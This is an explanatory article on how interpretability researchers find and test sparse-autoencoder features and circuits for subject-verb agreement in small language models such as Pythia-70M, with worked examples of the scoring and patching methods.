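# Sparse dictionary features and feature circuits for agreement and syntax in language models

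## Background on subject-verb agreement and dictionary features

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that an English verb takes a singular or plural form to match its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, mostly follow this rule without being programmed to. They learn it by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Agreement is a popular test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, because the right answer is rarely in dispute and the obvious shortcuts give the wrong one. Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a short list of "features", some of which seem to represent concepts such as "plural noun".

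### Why the nearest noun is a bad guide

In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because it agrees with "key", the head noun of the subject, meaning the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. The plural noun "cabinets", in the prepositional phrase "to the cabinets", is right next to the verb but doesn't affect its form. "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun that comes between subject and verb and whose number (singular or plural) may differ from the subject's. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the term only for nouns of the opposite number, while *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) also applies it to nouns that match. An error rate "with an attractor" therefore describes a harder test in the 2016 paper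 than in the 2021 paper.

"The girls that the teacher sees have" is harder. "That the teacher sees" is a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun, and it has its own subject and verb. One agreeing pair (teacher, sees) therefore sits inside another (girls, have). Agreeing with the nearest noun would wrongly give "has", and so would agreeing with the nearest subject, since "teacher" is a subject too. The singular "sees" is another misleading cue. Writers can also drop the "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", which removes the clearest sign that a clause has begun.

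Changing a single word can change which noun the next verb has to agree with. The verb has to agree with "toys" after "The toys of the boy" but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy", even though both phrases have the same nouns in the same order.

In ordinary text, the last noun before a verb usually has the same number as the subject, so the nearest-noun rule works for most sentences, although it always fails when the two differ. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that received only the nouns of Wikipedia sentences, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. A high score on natural text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about structure, and researchers write test sentences specifically to check for it. The same paper's LSTM (a type of network that predates today's models), trained explicitly on the task with full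 sentences, had an error rate of 3.2% across a single attractor with no relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause, and 25% when the clause lacked its "that".

People also make agreement errors. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) recounts Bock and Miller's classic finding (1991) that speakers who have to continue "the key to the cabinets..." often say "are" instead of "is".

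How well transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, handle subject-verb agreement depends heavily on the model and how it is prompted. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews two studies that seem to contradict each other. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 and RoBERTa models were nearly perfect on the inner verb of "The keys that the man holds", but fell below chance when three words separated that verb from its subject, as in "the man near the cabinet holds". Lampinen (2024) pointed out that these models had not been given instructions, as human subjects are. He tested Chinchilla, a much larger model, with two example sentences in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every nested structure.

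Large models can handle agreement, but they may not use anything like the general rule to do it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that errors on hard sentences are uneven, with some types much worse than others, and suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead. Scoring a model's answers won't settle this, because a good enough set of heuristics gives the same answers as the rule on most tests, so researchers also study how models compute agreement internally.

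### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. Pythia-70M, a small open model used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. When a plural noun like "girls" is a single token with no separate "-s", the model has to learn from usage that it is plural.

Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Pythia-70M). The layers then add to this vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token, layer $\ell$ does this:

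$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term comes from several attention heads. Each head copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Heads are the only components that move information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values, usually called neurons, and then compresses the result back to the original length.

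After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so that total cancels when two tokens are compared:

$$\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}) = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

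This difference is the usual measure of how strongly a model prefers the plural verb.

For agreement, the main consequence is that "girls" and "sees" have separate residual streams. The model predicts "have" from the stream of "sees", so some attention head has to bring the plural information over. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, spell out a guess at the whole route for "The man I saw yesterday":

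1. The vector for "man" carries a direction that marks it as singular, probably from the very start.
2. In some later layer, a head working at "yesterday" gives a high attention score to "man", because "man" is the subject of the coming verb.
3. The head copies the singular marking across, and its output matrix converts it into a direction that amounts to "produce a singular verb".
4. The unembedding vectors of "is", "does" and "says" share that direction, so their logits rise.

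They offer this as a hypothesis to search with. Testing it requires some way to find a "singular" direction among 512 unlabelled numbers.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Interpreting a language model's neuron activations one at a time tends to work poorly, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

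The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If most properties of text are absent most of the time, a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each one its own combination of neurons, with some overlap between combinations. Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and the network has one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one context, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two of the contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

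The case against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker for MLP neurons than for the coordinates of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream can be rotated, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. MLP neurons each pass separately through a nonlinear function, which gives more reason to study them individually. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public dictionaries for MLP layers and found that a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers line up closely with single MLP neurons, which casts doubt on the view that neurons are useless for analysis.

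### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set is its dictionary. A feature is one direction in the dictionary, together with the strength at which it is active on a given token. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

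$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the unit vector for the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's nonnegative strength, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A feature circuit keeps this error as a separate node. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues use dictionaries with 32,768 features, 64 times the activation's 512 dimensions.

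With that much room, an SAE could rebuild everything by copying the original coordinates, and nobody would learn anything. Training therefore penalises activity as well as error. The classic version minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more strengths to zero.

A toy case shows how the pieces fit. Let activations have two coordinates and the dictionary three features: "plural noun" with direction (1, 0), "word for a person" with direction (0, 1), and "relative clause" with direction (−0.6, 0.8). The bias is (0.1, 0.2) and λ is 0.2. Suppose the activation on "girls" is (2.1, 1.3). The cheapest description uses "plural noun" at 1.9, "person" at 1.0 and "relative clause" at 0:

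$$1.9\,(1, 0) + 1.0\,(0, 1) + (0.1, 0.2) = (2.0, 1.2)$$

The error is (0.1, 0.1). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58, for a total of 0.60. Strengths of 2.0 and 1.1 would rebuild the vector exactly, but the larger penalty would raise the total to 0.62. "Plural noun" at 2.825 and "relative clause" at 1.375 would also rebuild it exactly, but the total would be 0.84, so the penalty keeps the irrelevant clause feature out.

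Now suppose the activation on "that" is (−1.1, 1.8), which is "relative clause" at strength 2 plus the bias. The second coordinate is high on both words for unrelated reasons, so it would look polysemantic if read as a neuron. The three features distinguish the two cases.

The toy example also shows shrinkage, a known defect. The winning strengths are each 0.1 too low because the penalty increases with strength. Two newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinkage, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

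Every design has a trade-off between a short list of features and an accurate one. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports measurements for TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. "Loss recovered" is roughly how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the rebuilt vector replaces the original.

| Active features per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
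|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.11 | 93.0% |
| 40 | 2.50 | 95.4% |
| 160 | 1.30 | 98.3% |
| 640 | 0.15 | 99.9% |

The dictionary in the last row uses too many features per token to give a short list, although its results look excellent. Only 23.3% of its features, about 950, ever fired on the evaluation text, and roughly two thirds of those are active at any given token. A wider dictionary helps somewhat. With 65,536 features and 20 active, the squared error drops from 3.11 to 2.35.

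A transcoder is a sparse network, closely related to the SAE, that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features therefore describe the layer's computation and not just its activations.

### Patching and ablation

SAE training does not take into account how the model later uses an activation, so a feature might track plural nouns perfectly and have no influence on the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia-70M, only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect verb choice when altered. Identifying those features requires an intervention, and two kinds are common.

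Activation patching sets one part of the model to the value it has on a different input. For example, to measure a feature's indirect effect on agreement, researchers run the model on "The teacher", replace the feature's value with its value from "The teachers", and record how much the preference for "are" over "is" changes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, favours this approach because the inserted value is one the component would really take. The choice of second input matters a great deal because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, patching finds only the components whose values differ between the two prompts. Swapping "teacher" for "teachers" finds the parts that handle number but misses any part that represents that a verb comes next, since its value is the same on both.

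Mean ablation replaces a value with its average over the dataset. If a plural feature has strength 2 on "girls" and 0 on "girl", and the dataset has equal numbers of each, mean ablation sets it to 1 everywhere, so the feature no longer carries any information about the subject of a given sentence. The method is convenient for switching off thousands of parts of the model at once while preserving general information about the task. Its drawback is that it can set a feature to a strength that never occurs in the dataset, such as 1 in this example.

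Researchers use both to build and check circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computation graph. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features and error terms. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with a rule for what replaces everything outside it.

Such a circuit for "The girls that the teacher sees have" raises two questions. The first is whether its features match grammatical categories such as "plural noun" or "subject", or whether their labels suggest a closer match than there is. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The second question is whether the circuit accounts for what the model does, so that the model still produces the right verb when only the circuit is left running.

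## Choosing the sentences, the score and the dictionary

A search for agreement features needs test sentences, a score for how strongly the model favors one verb form over another, and a dictionary to describe the activations. Each choice affects which features the search finds, so two studies of the same model can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

### The sentences

The usual test item is a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". If copying an activation from one prompt into the other changes the verb, the cause must be the subject's number, because nothing else differs.

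Marks and colleagues use four sentence structures, which they adapted from Finlayson and colleagues:

| Structure | Example prompt | Correct verb | Noun whose number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | athlete |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | secretaries |

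The two relative-clause prompts start with the same words but test different nouns. A feature that only marked the number of the first noun would favor the right verb after the clause but often the wrong one inside it. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) includes another structure that tests for this shortcut, as in "The bankers knew the officer smiles".

Finlayson and colleagues also used sentences with one or two adverbs before the verb, such as "The father openly and deliberately avoids". These are worth putting back because they separate the effect of distance from that of structure. Two adverbs put the verb as far from its subject as a prepositional phrase does, yet in GPT-2 only the prepositional phrase weakened the preference for the correct verb.

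Researchers generate the pairs from templates, sentence frames with slots for nouns and verbs. In "The [noun] that the [noun] [verb]", the subject is always the second token, so researchers can average a feature's effect at that position over hundreds of sentences. The positions line up only if both forms of every noun are single tokens, since a plural that splits into two would shift everything after it. With templates, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature on two different tokens as two nodes. On ordinary text, where positions don't line up, they sum each feature's effects over the whole sentence, which loses the information about where it acted. Generating sentences also keeps the model from relying on word combinations common in its training text, which is why Finlayson and colleagues didn't take theirs from a corpus.

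Templates make the sentences less varied. If every subject in the templates is a person, a feature for groups of people will look exactly like a feature for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that seems to mark only plural nouns for people. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that agreement accuracy depends on the particular nouns and verbs in the test.

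Templates can also hide features. Solinsky and Pakhomov took three sentence sets from Marks and colleagues and added a fourth, 200 pairs of longer, 11-token prompts that they wrote with ChatGPT and edited by hand. In Pythia-70M, only the longer prompts revealed features that mark singular nouns. A good precaution is to search with templates and then test the result on natural text, as Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did with Wikipedia sentences in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

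The attractor's number also needs balancing. Each minimal pair already contains one singular and one plural subject, but the attractor is the same in both prompts, so half the pairs should have a singular attractor and half a plural one. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs balanced this way to find circuit components and 192 separate pairs to evaluate them.

Without this balance, an average can be badly misleading. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2's verb predictions were more certain when the relative clause between the subject and verb was singular than when it was plural. For the verb inside the clause, a plural noun outside it greatly weakened the preference for a correct singular verb and greatly strengthened the preference for a correct plural one. Reporting the combinations separately also helps, because overall accuracy can hide where the errors occur. Yao and colleagues' larger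 model, Pythia-1B, reached 94.8% overall accuracy by the end of training, but its remaining errors were on sentences whose attractor had the opposite number from the subject.

Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. Early in training, their models always preferred the singular verb. That scores 50% if each prompt is counted separately, but the models got under 2% of pairs right.

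### One verb pair or hundreds

The simplest score is the log-probability difference between two forms of one verb, such as "are" and "is". Marks and colleagues put the verb that suits the patched-in prompt first, so a positive change means the patch pushed the model towards the other grammatical number. Yao and colleagues use the same kind of difference. At the end of training, the median over their ten Pythia-410M models was 3.39 in favour of the correct verb, which makes it about 30 times as likely as the wrong one. Accuracy has to be measured separately, because between training step 2,000 and the end of training this median margin barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39, while median accuracy fell from 96.9% to 91.7%.

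Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that one verb pair is not enough, because "is" and "are" also form the present progressive ("are running"), while "has" and "have" form the perfect ("have run"). A feature related to tense or aspect could therefore be mistaken for a number feature, though I think this risk is narrower than it sounds.

The difference cancels anything that raises the probability of both forms by the same factor, so a feature is a problem only if it favors one form over the other, for example by promoting the word "are" in particular.

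An older reason to test many verbs is that hand-picked ones make models look better than they are, as *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) showed. On sentences like the one about the bankers, GPT-2 XL scored 0.89 with the usual few verbs and 0.65 when 1,265 verbs counted equally. Yet 0.96 of the probability it gave to those verbs went to correct forms, because it mostly made mistakes on verbs it was unlikely to use. The equal-weight score measures how well a model conjugates verbs regardless of how likely it is to use them, while the share of probability measures how likely its own output is to be grammatical. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also pools probability, over about 1,100 verb pairs.

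Solinsky and Pakhomov's score covers 367 pairs and works with logarithms, since "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" would otherwise swamp the rest. For each prompt, it is

$$N \sum_v w_v\, p_v \ln \frac{P(v_{\text{sg}})}{P(v_{\text{pl}})}, \qquad w_v = \frac{-1}{\ln\left(P_0(v_{\text{sg}}) + P_0(v_{\text{pl}})\right)}$$

Here $P$ is a probability after the patch and $P_0$ is a probability before it. The weight $w_v$ reduces the influence of verbs that the model was unlikely to produce. The other two factors penalise side effects. The factor $p_v$ is 1 if the patch leaves the combined probability of the two forms unchanged and smaller otherwise, and $N$ does the same for all the tokens that aren't verbs.

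The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "The girls that the teacher sees", and each patch sets one feature to its value on the singular prompt. One feature affects only the verb "be", while the other affects grammatical number in general.

| Verb pair | Before | "Be" feature patched | Number feature patched | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is / are | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.43 |
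| has / have | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.31 |
| says / say | 0.0004 / 0.0006 | 0.0004 / 0.0006 | 0.0006 / 0.0004 | 0.14 |

On "is/are" alone, the "be" feature has the larger change, 1.39 against 0.98 for the number feature. The weighted score reverses the order, with 0.60 for the "be" feature and 0.88 for the number feature. (Both penalties are 1 here because no pair's total changes.) Pooling the probabilities can't separate the two features, because the singular share rises from 22% to 43% in both cases.

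The weighted score has two problems. First, a low value can mean either that a feature hardly affects number or that it strongly affects both number and something else. A feature that signals both "a verb comes next" and "make it plural" would score lower because of the first signal, even though it might be the feature the model uses. Second, the weights fall slowly as probability decreases. A pair with a total probability of 0.0001 still has a quarter of the weight of a pair at 0.1, so hundreds of rare verbs can together outweigh the common ones, and the model is less reliable on rare verbs. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005.

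Most of the work in building the verb list is dealing with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. "Uphold" is one token in Pythia's vocabulary, but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov left out verbs like this because one run of the model gives the probability of every single-token verb, but a two-token verb needs another run. They kept only lowercase forms with a leading space, since few verbs have single tokens for every combination of capitals and spaces. They also dropped words that are often nouns, because the probability of "houses" after "The city" doesn't show whether it is a singular verb or a plural noun.

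These filters leave mostly common verbs whose two forms are separate, memorised tokens. A feature that adds "-s" to rarer verbs would score very low, even though it might be the closest thing in the model to a grammar-book rule. A single pair is probably good enough for a first search, provided the candidates are then tested on many verbs.

### How the sparsity rule affects features

The main dictionaries in this work differ in several ways at once:

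| Dictionary | Features | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 32,768 (64 times the model's width) | L1 penalty |
| Gemma Scope, as Marks and colleagues use it on Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 (8 times the width, by their count) | JumpReLU |
| Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia-70M | 32,768 or 16,384 | TopK, with 32 active |
| Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Matryoshka |

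The third row has two sizes because Solinsky and Pakhomov's paper is inconsistent. The text gives 32,768 features but also "32 times" the width of 512, which is 16,384. Their appendix also gives 16,384.

The L1 penalty, used earlier in the toy example with "girls", grows with a feature's strength. Suppose a feature's direction is at right angles to everything else active on the token and its true strength is $s$. The penalised error $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest when the estimated strength $f$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strong plural marking of 2 becomes 1.9, a weak one of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.

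*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) instead penalises the number of active features, whatever their strength. Each active feature adds λ to the loss, while leaving out a feature of strength $s$ adds $s^2$, so keeping it lowers the loss only if $s^2 > \lambda$. With the same λ, the marking of 2 keeps its full strength, but the marking of 0.3 drops to zero, since leaving it out adds only 0.09. (Real training runs tune λ separately for each design, so JumpReLU doesn't necessarily lose more.) Because of this cutoff, a gradual change can look like a grammatical boundary. If a plural marking fades slowly over a relative clause, the feature will switch off abruptly at whichever word takes it below the threshold.

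With TopK, whether a feature is kept on a token depends on which other features are active there. An activation of 0.3 is kept on a token where it is among the 32 strongest, but dropped on a token with 32 stronger features, even if the model carries the same information about grammatical number on both. A feature's absence from relative clauses may therefore be due to stronger features on those tokens rather than to syntax.

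Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in 2025. It trains nested groups of features, from a small first group up to the whole dictionary, and each group has to rebuild the activation by itself. This favours broad features such as "plural noun" in the first group and makes it harder for training to replace them with many narrow ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov's Matryoshka SAEs rebuilt activations slightly less well than their TopK SAEs.

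The usual risk with a large dictionary is that it splits a feature like "plural noun" into narrower ones, such as plural people and plural objects. A small dictionary may have no separate feature for something rare, such as the plural subject of a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features unnecessarily, since several pairs of features behaved almost identically. Comparing models is harder still. Marks and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia and Gemma differ in size and sparsity rule, so a difference between the two models' features could come from the dictionaries.

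### Where to place the dictionary

An SAE can describe the residual stream, or only what an attention or MLP layer adds to it. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, so a plural feature there shows that information about grammatical number is present but doesn't show which layer added it. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore avoid the residual stream and use the attention and MLP outputs. Marks and colleagues use all three, so the same information about number can appear in several nodes.

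Reconstruction errors also worsen the model's predictions more in the residual stream. In Marks and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. The SAEs explained similar shares of the variance in all three places. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma, and their explanation is that later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas a single layer's output is only a small part of it.

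Only attention moves information between tokens, so attention outputs are the natural place to look for number information arriving at the verb. MLP outputs are better for finding what the model computes at one position, although an SAE there describes only the result, while a transcoder also covers the input. Pythia-70M runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives each token before any context has reached it. A "plural noun" feature in that layer can therefore reflect only the word itself, not its role in the sentence. In Gemma, the MLP comes after attention, so a feature in the first MLP layer may already depend on context.

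"Attention output" can refer to different vectors. Marks and colleagues' Pythia SAEs take as input what the attention layer adds to the residual stream, while the Gemma Scope SAEs take the combined output of the heads before the layer's final matrix. When Marks and colleagues studied Gemma, they also left out the embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, because the available SAE was small and experimental. Their Gemma circuits therefore can't contain an embedding feature for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own embedding SAE and did find such features.

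Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary is in a useful place. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on the query and key vectors, which determine how much one token attends to another, hoping to find a feature for "subject of this verb". These SAEs explained an exceptionally high share of the variance. The researchers then took a head that carries plural information from the subject to the last token and removed the query features one at a time. About 11.0% of the features weakened the connection by more than half when removed, as did 11.6% of random directions, so they gave up on those dictionaries. Their TopK SAEs also explained about as much variance in an untrained copy of Pythia-70M, which has learned no grammar, as in the trained model.

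## Finding and testing features for grammatical number

A set of dictionaries has too many features to test each one properly. Solinsky and Pakhomov's Matryoshka dictionaries have 8,192 features for each of Pythia-70M's 12 attention and MLP outputs, or 98,304 in total, and each can act on any token. Solinsky and Pakhomov first discard most features with a statistical test that takes little compute. They then patch the remaining features to see which ones change the verb, and check how those behave when the model runs without intervention.

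### Screening with Cliff's delta

A number feature should have clearly different values on singular and plural prompts. Cliff's delta measures this by comparing every plural value with every singular value:

$$\delta = \frac{\#(\text{plural} > \text{singular}) - \#(\text{plural} < \text{singular})}{n_{\text{plural}} \times n_{\text{singular}}}$$

It is 1 if every plural value is higher, −1 if every singular value is higher, and near 0 if the two groups overlap heavily. Here is an invented sample for one feature:

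| Noun | Value on singular | Value on plural |
|---|---|---|
| girl(s) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| man / men | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| car(s) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| teacher(s) | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The plural value is higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is "cars" (0.9) against "teacher" (1.1). Delta is therefore (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. Solinsky and Pakhomov keep features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7, so this one passes. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.7 means that the plural value is higher in 85% of comparisons.

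Delta depends only on the order of the values, so a few extreme ones can't distort it. But for the same reason, a feature that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 on every plural noun gets a perfect 1, even if the change is too small to affect anything.

Ties can also make a useful feature fail. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns for people and exactly zero on everything else, and 60% of the plural nouns in the sample refer to people. The other 40% tie with the singular nouns, so delta is 0.6 and the feature fails, even though it separates plural from singular nouns for people. Solinsky and Pakhomov mostly avoid this because they define a feature's value as the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. That value is rarely exactly zero, can be negative, and is defined even on tokens where the TopK rule would drop the feature. Screening the same dictionary by its sparse strengths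 could give a different list of candidates.

### Why gradients miss features

Even after this screen, patching every candidate takes a lot of compute. A common shortcut uses the gradient, which measures how much the verb score would change if a feature's value changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature.

The effect of a tiny change in a feature may not predict the effect of a large one. Suppose a later neuron adds max(0, *x* − 0.5) to the score for plural verbs, where *x* is the feature's value. At *x* = 0 the gradient is zero, because the neuron stays off if *x* rises slightly. But patching *x* to 2 adds 1.5 to the score.

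Solinsky and Pakhomov ran into this problem when they looked for features that would turn singular subjects plural. They considered the 60 features with the strongest gradients. On sentences like "The man in the park", they found three features in the output of the first MLP layer, named 0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829. The first number is the layer, counting from zero, and the last is the feature's position in the dictionary. For the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The man that the dog", they found only 0:mlp:134 with the same search. Yet when they patched the other two at full size on "dog", both strongly promoted plural verbs.

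Solinsky and Pakhomov kept a looser gradient filter for Pythia, which passes the 100 most positive and 100 most negative features at each position. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, even that filter missed important features in the embeddings, especially for the verb inside the clause. They suspect that gradients shrink as they propagate back to the earliest layers of these larger models. They instead patched all 16,384 Gemma embedding features and all 32,768 Llama ones individually, and found number features that the gradients had missed. The same exhaustive search in Pythia's embeddings found nothing new. A feature's absence from a gradient-based list is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect, particularly in the early layers of a larger model.

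### Patching in both directions

For the patching itself, Solinsky and Pakhomov take a minimal pair and exchange one feature's value between the two prompts. They measure the result with the many-verb score described earlier, which is higher when the model favours singular verbs. The strength of a feature is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes. For a patch that makes a plural prompt more singular, this is

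$$\text{strength}_{\text{pl}\to\text{sg}} = \frac{B_{\text{patched plural}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

where $B$ is the verb score. The formula for the opposite direction swaps "singular" and "plural" throughout.

Suppose the score is 1.2 after "The dog that the cat sees" and −1.0 after "The dogs that the cat sees", a gap of 2.2. Giving "dogs" the feature value from "dog" raises the plural prompt's score from −1.0 to 0.1, so the strength is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. Giving "dog" the value from "dogs" lowers the singular prompt's score from 1.2 to 0.98, so the strength is 0.22/2.2 = 0.1. A strength of 1 means the patch moves the score all the way to the other prompt's score. A strength above 1 means it moves the score past that point, and a negative strength means it moves the score in the opposite direction.

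Solinsky and Pakhomov count a feature as important if its average strength over all pairs exceeds 0.2 in at least one direction. They measure links between features with the same formula, replacing the verb score with the value of a later feature. If swapping a noun feature's value moves a verb feature halfway to its value on the other prompt, the link has a strength of 0.5.

### A feature can work without being in use

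Feature 4:mlp:961 shows why one more check is necessary. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value on the last token of prompts like "The dogs that the cat sees", it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs, so it looked like the feature Pythia uses to choose "are" after a relative clause.

They then looked at the ordinary values of 4:mlp:961, with no patching. On those prompts, it followed the number of "cat", the noun inside the clause, not "dogs". The model can't be using it to make the verb after the clause agree with "dogs", because its value doesn't depend on "dogs". It may have a role in agreement inside the clause, where Solinsky and Pakhomov did find verb features in the same layer.

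If the model uses a feature for agreement, then first, changing the subject's number must change the feature, and second, changing the feature must change the verb. Setting the feature to a chosen value tests only the second condition. Many directions satisfy that condition, because any direction that later layers convert into higher logits for "are" and "have" will promote plural verbs. Swapping the feature's values between the two prompts of a minimal pair tests both conditions at once. The noun inside the clause is the same in both prompts, so 4:mlp:961 should have almost the same value in both, and swapping its values should do almost nothing.

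Solinsky and Pakhomov's own check is stricter. It requires the feature's ordinary values to fall into two narrow ranges that don't overlap, one for contexts where the hypothesis predicts a high value and one for contexts where it predicts a low value. This protects against mistaken labels, but it could reject a feature whose value varies gradually.

The same problem arises in work that doesn't use dictionaries. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict grammatical number from BERT's activations, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate on nouns and verbs in every layer. This accuracy doesn't show which layers use the information the probes detect, or whether BERT uses it at all.

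To find out, they removed the information and tested whether agreement suffered. If a probe has the weight vector $\theta$, the following step deletes whatever the activation $r$ contains along that direction:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could recover number. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs. Number information moved from the noun to the verb between the 3rd and 8th of BERT's 12 layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. Pythia is a different kind of model, but it also has separate features for nouns and verbs.

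### The number features in Pythia-70M

The noun features begin in the embeddings, before the model has processed any context. Solinsky and Pakhomov label these "we", for the embedding matrix. They listed the tokens with the highest values on three of them:

| Feature | Examples from the list | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| we:108 | men, women, children, workers, farmers, hospitals, corporations, cities | People and organisations |
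| we:1173 | balloons, lamps, trucks, cameras, screws, batteries | Physical objects |
| we:365 | poets, songs, churches, prophets, paintings, emails | Art, religion and communication |

Solinsky and Pakhomov describe we:108 as a feature for human or animate plurals. "Hospitals" and "counties" fit that description poorly, and a label such as "plural nouns for people and the bodies they form" would cover more of the top tokens. A list of top tokens can also make a feature look narrower than it is. The top tokens for we:1173 are mostly objects, but the feature had a strong effect on the verb in all four sentence sets, whose example subjects include lawyers, boys and dogs. It is probably a broad plural feature that is strongest on objects.

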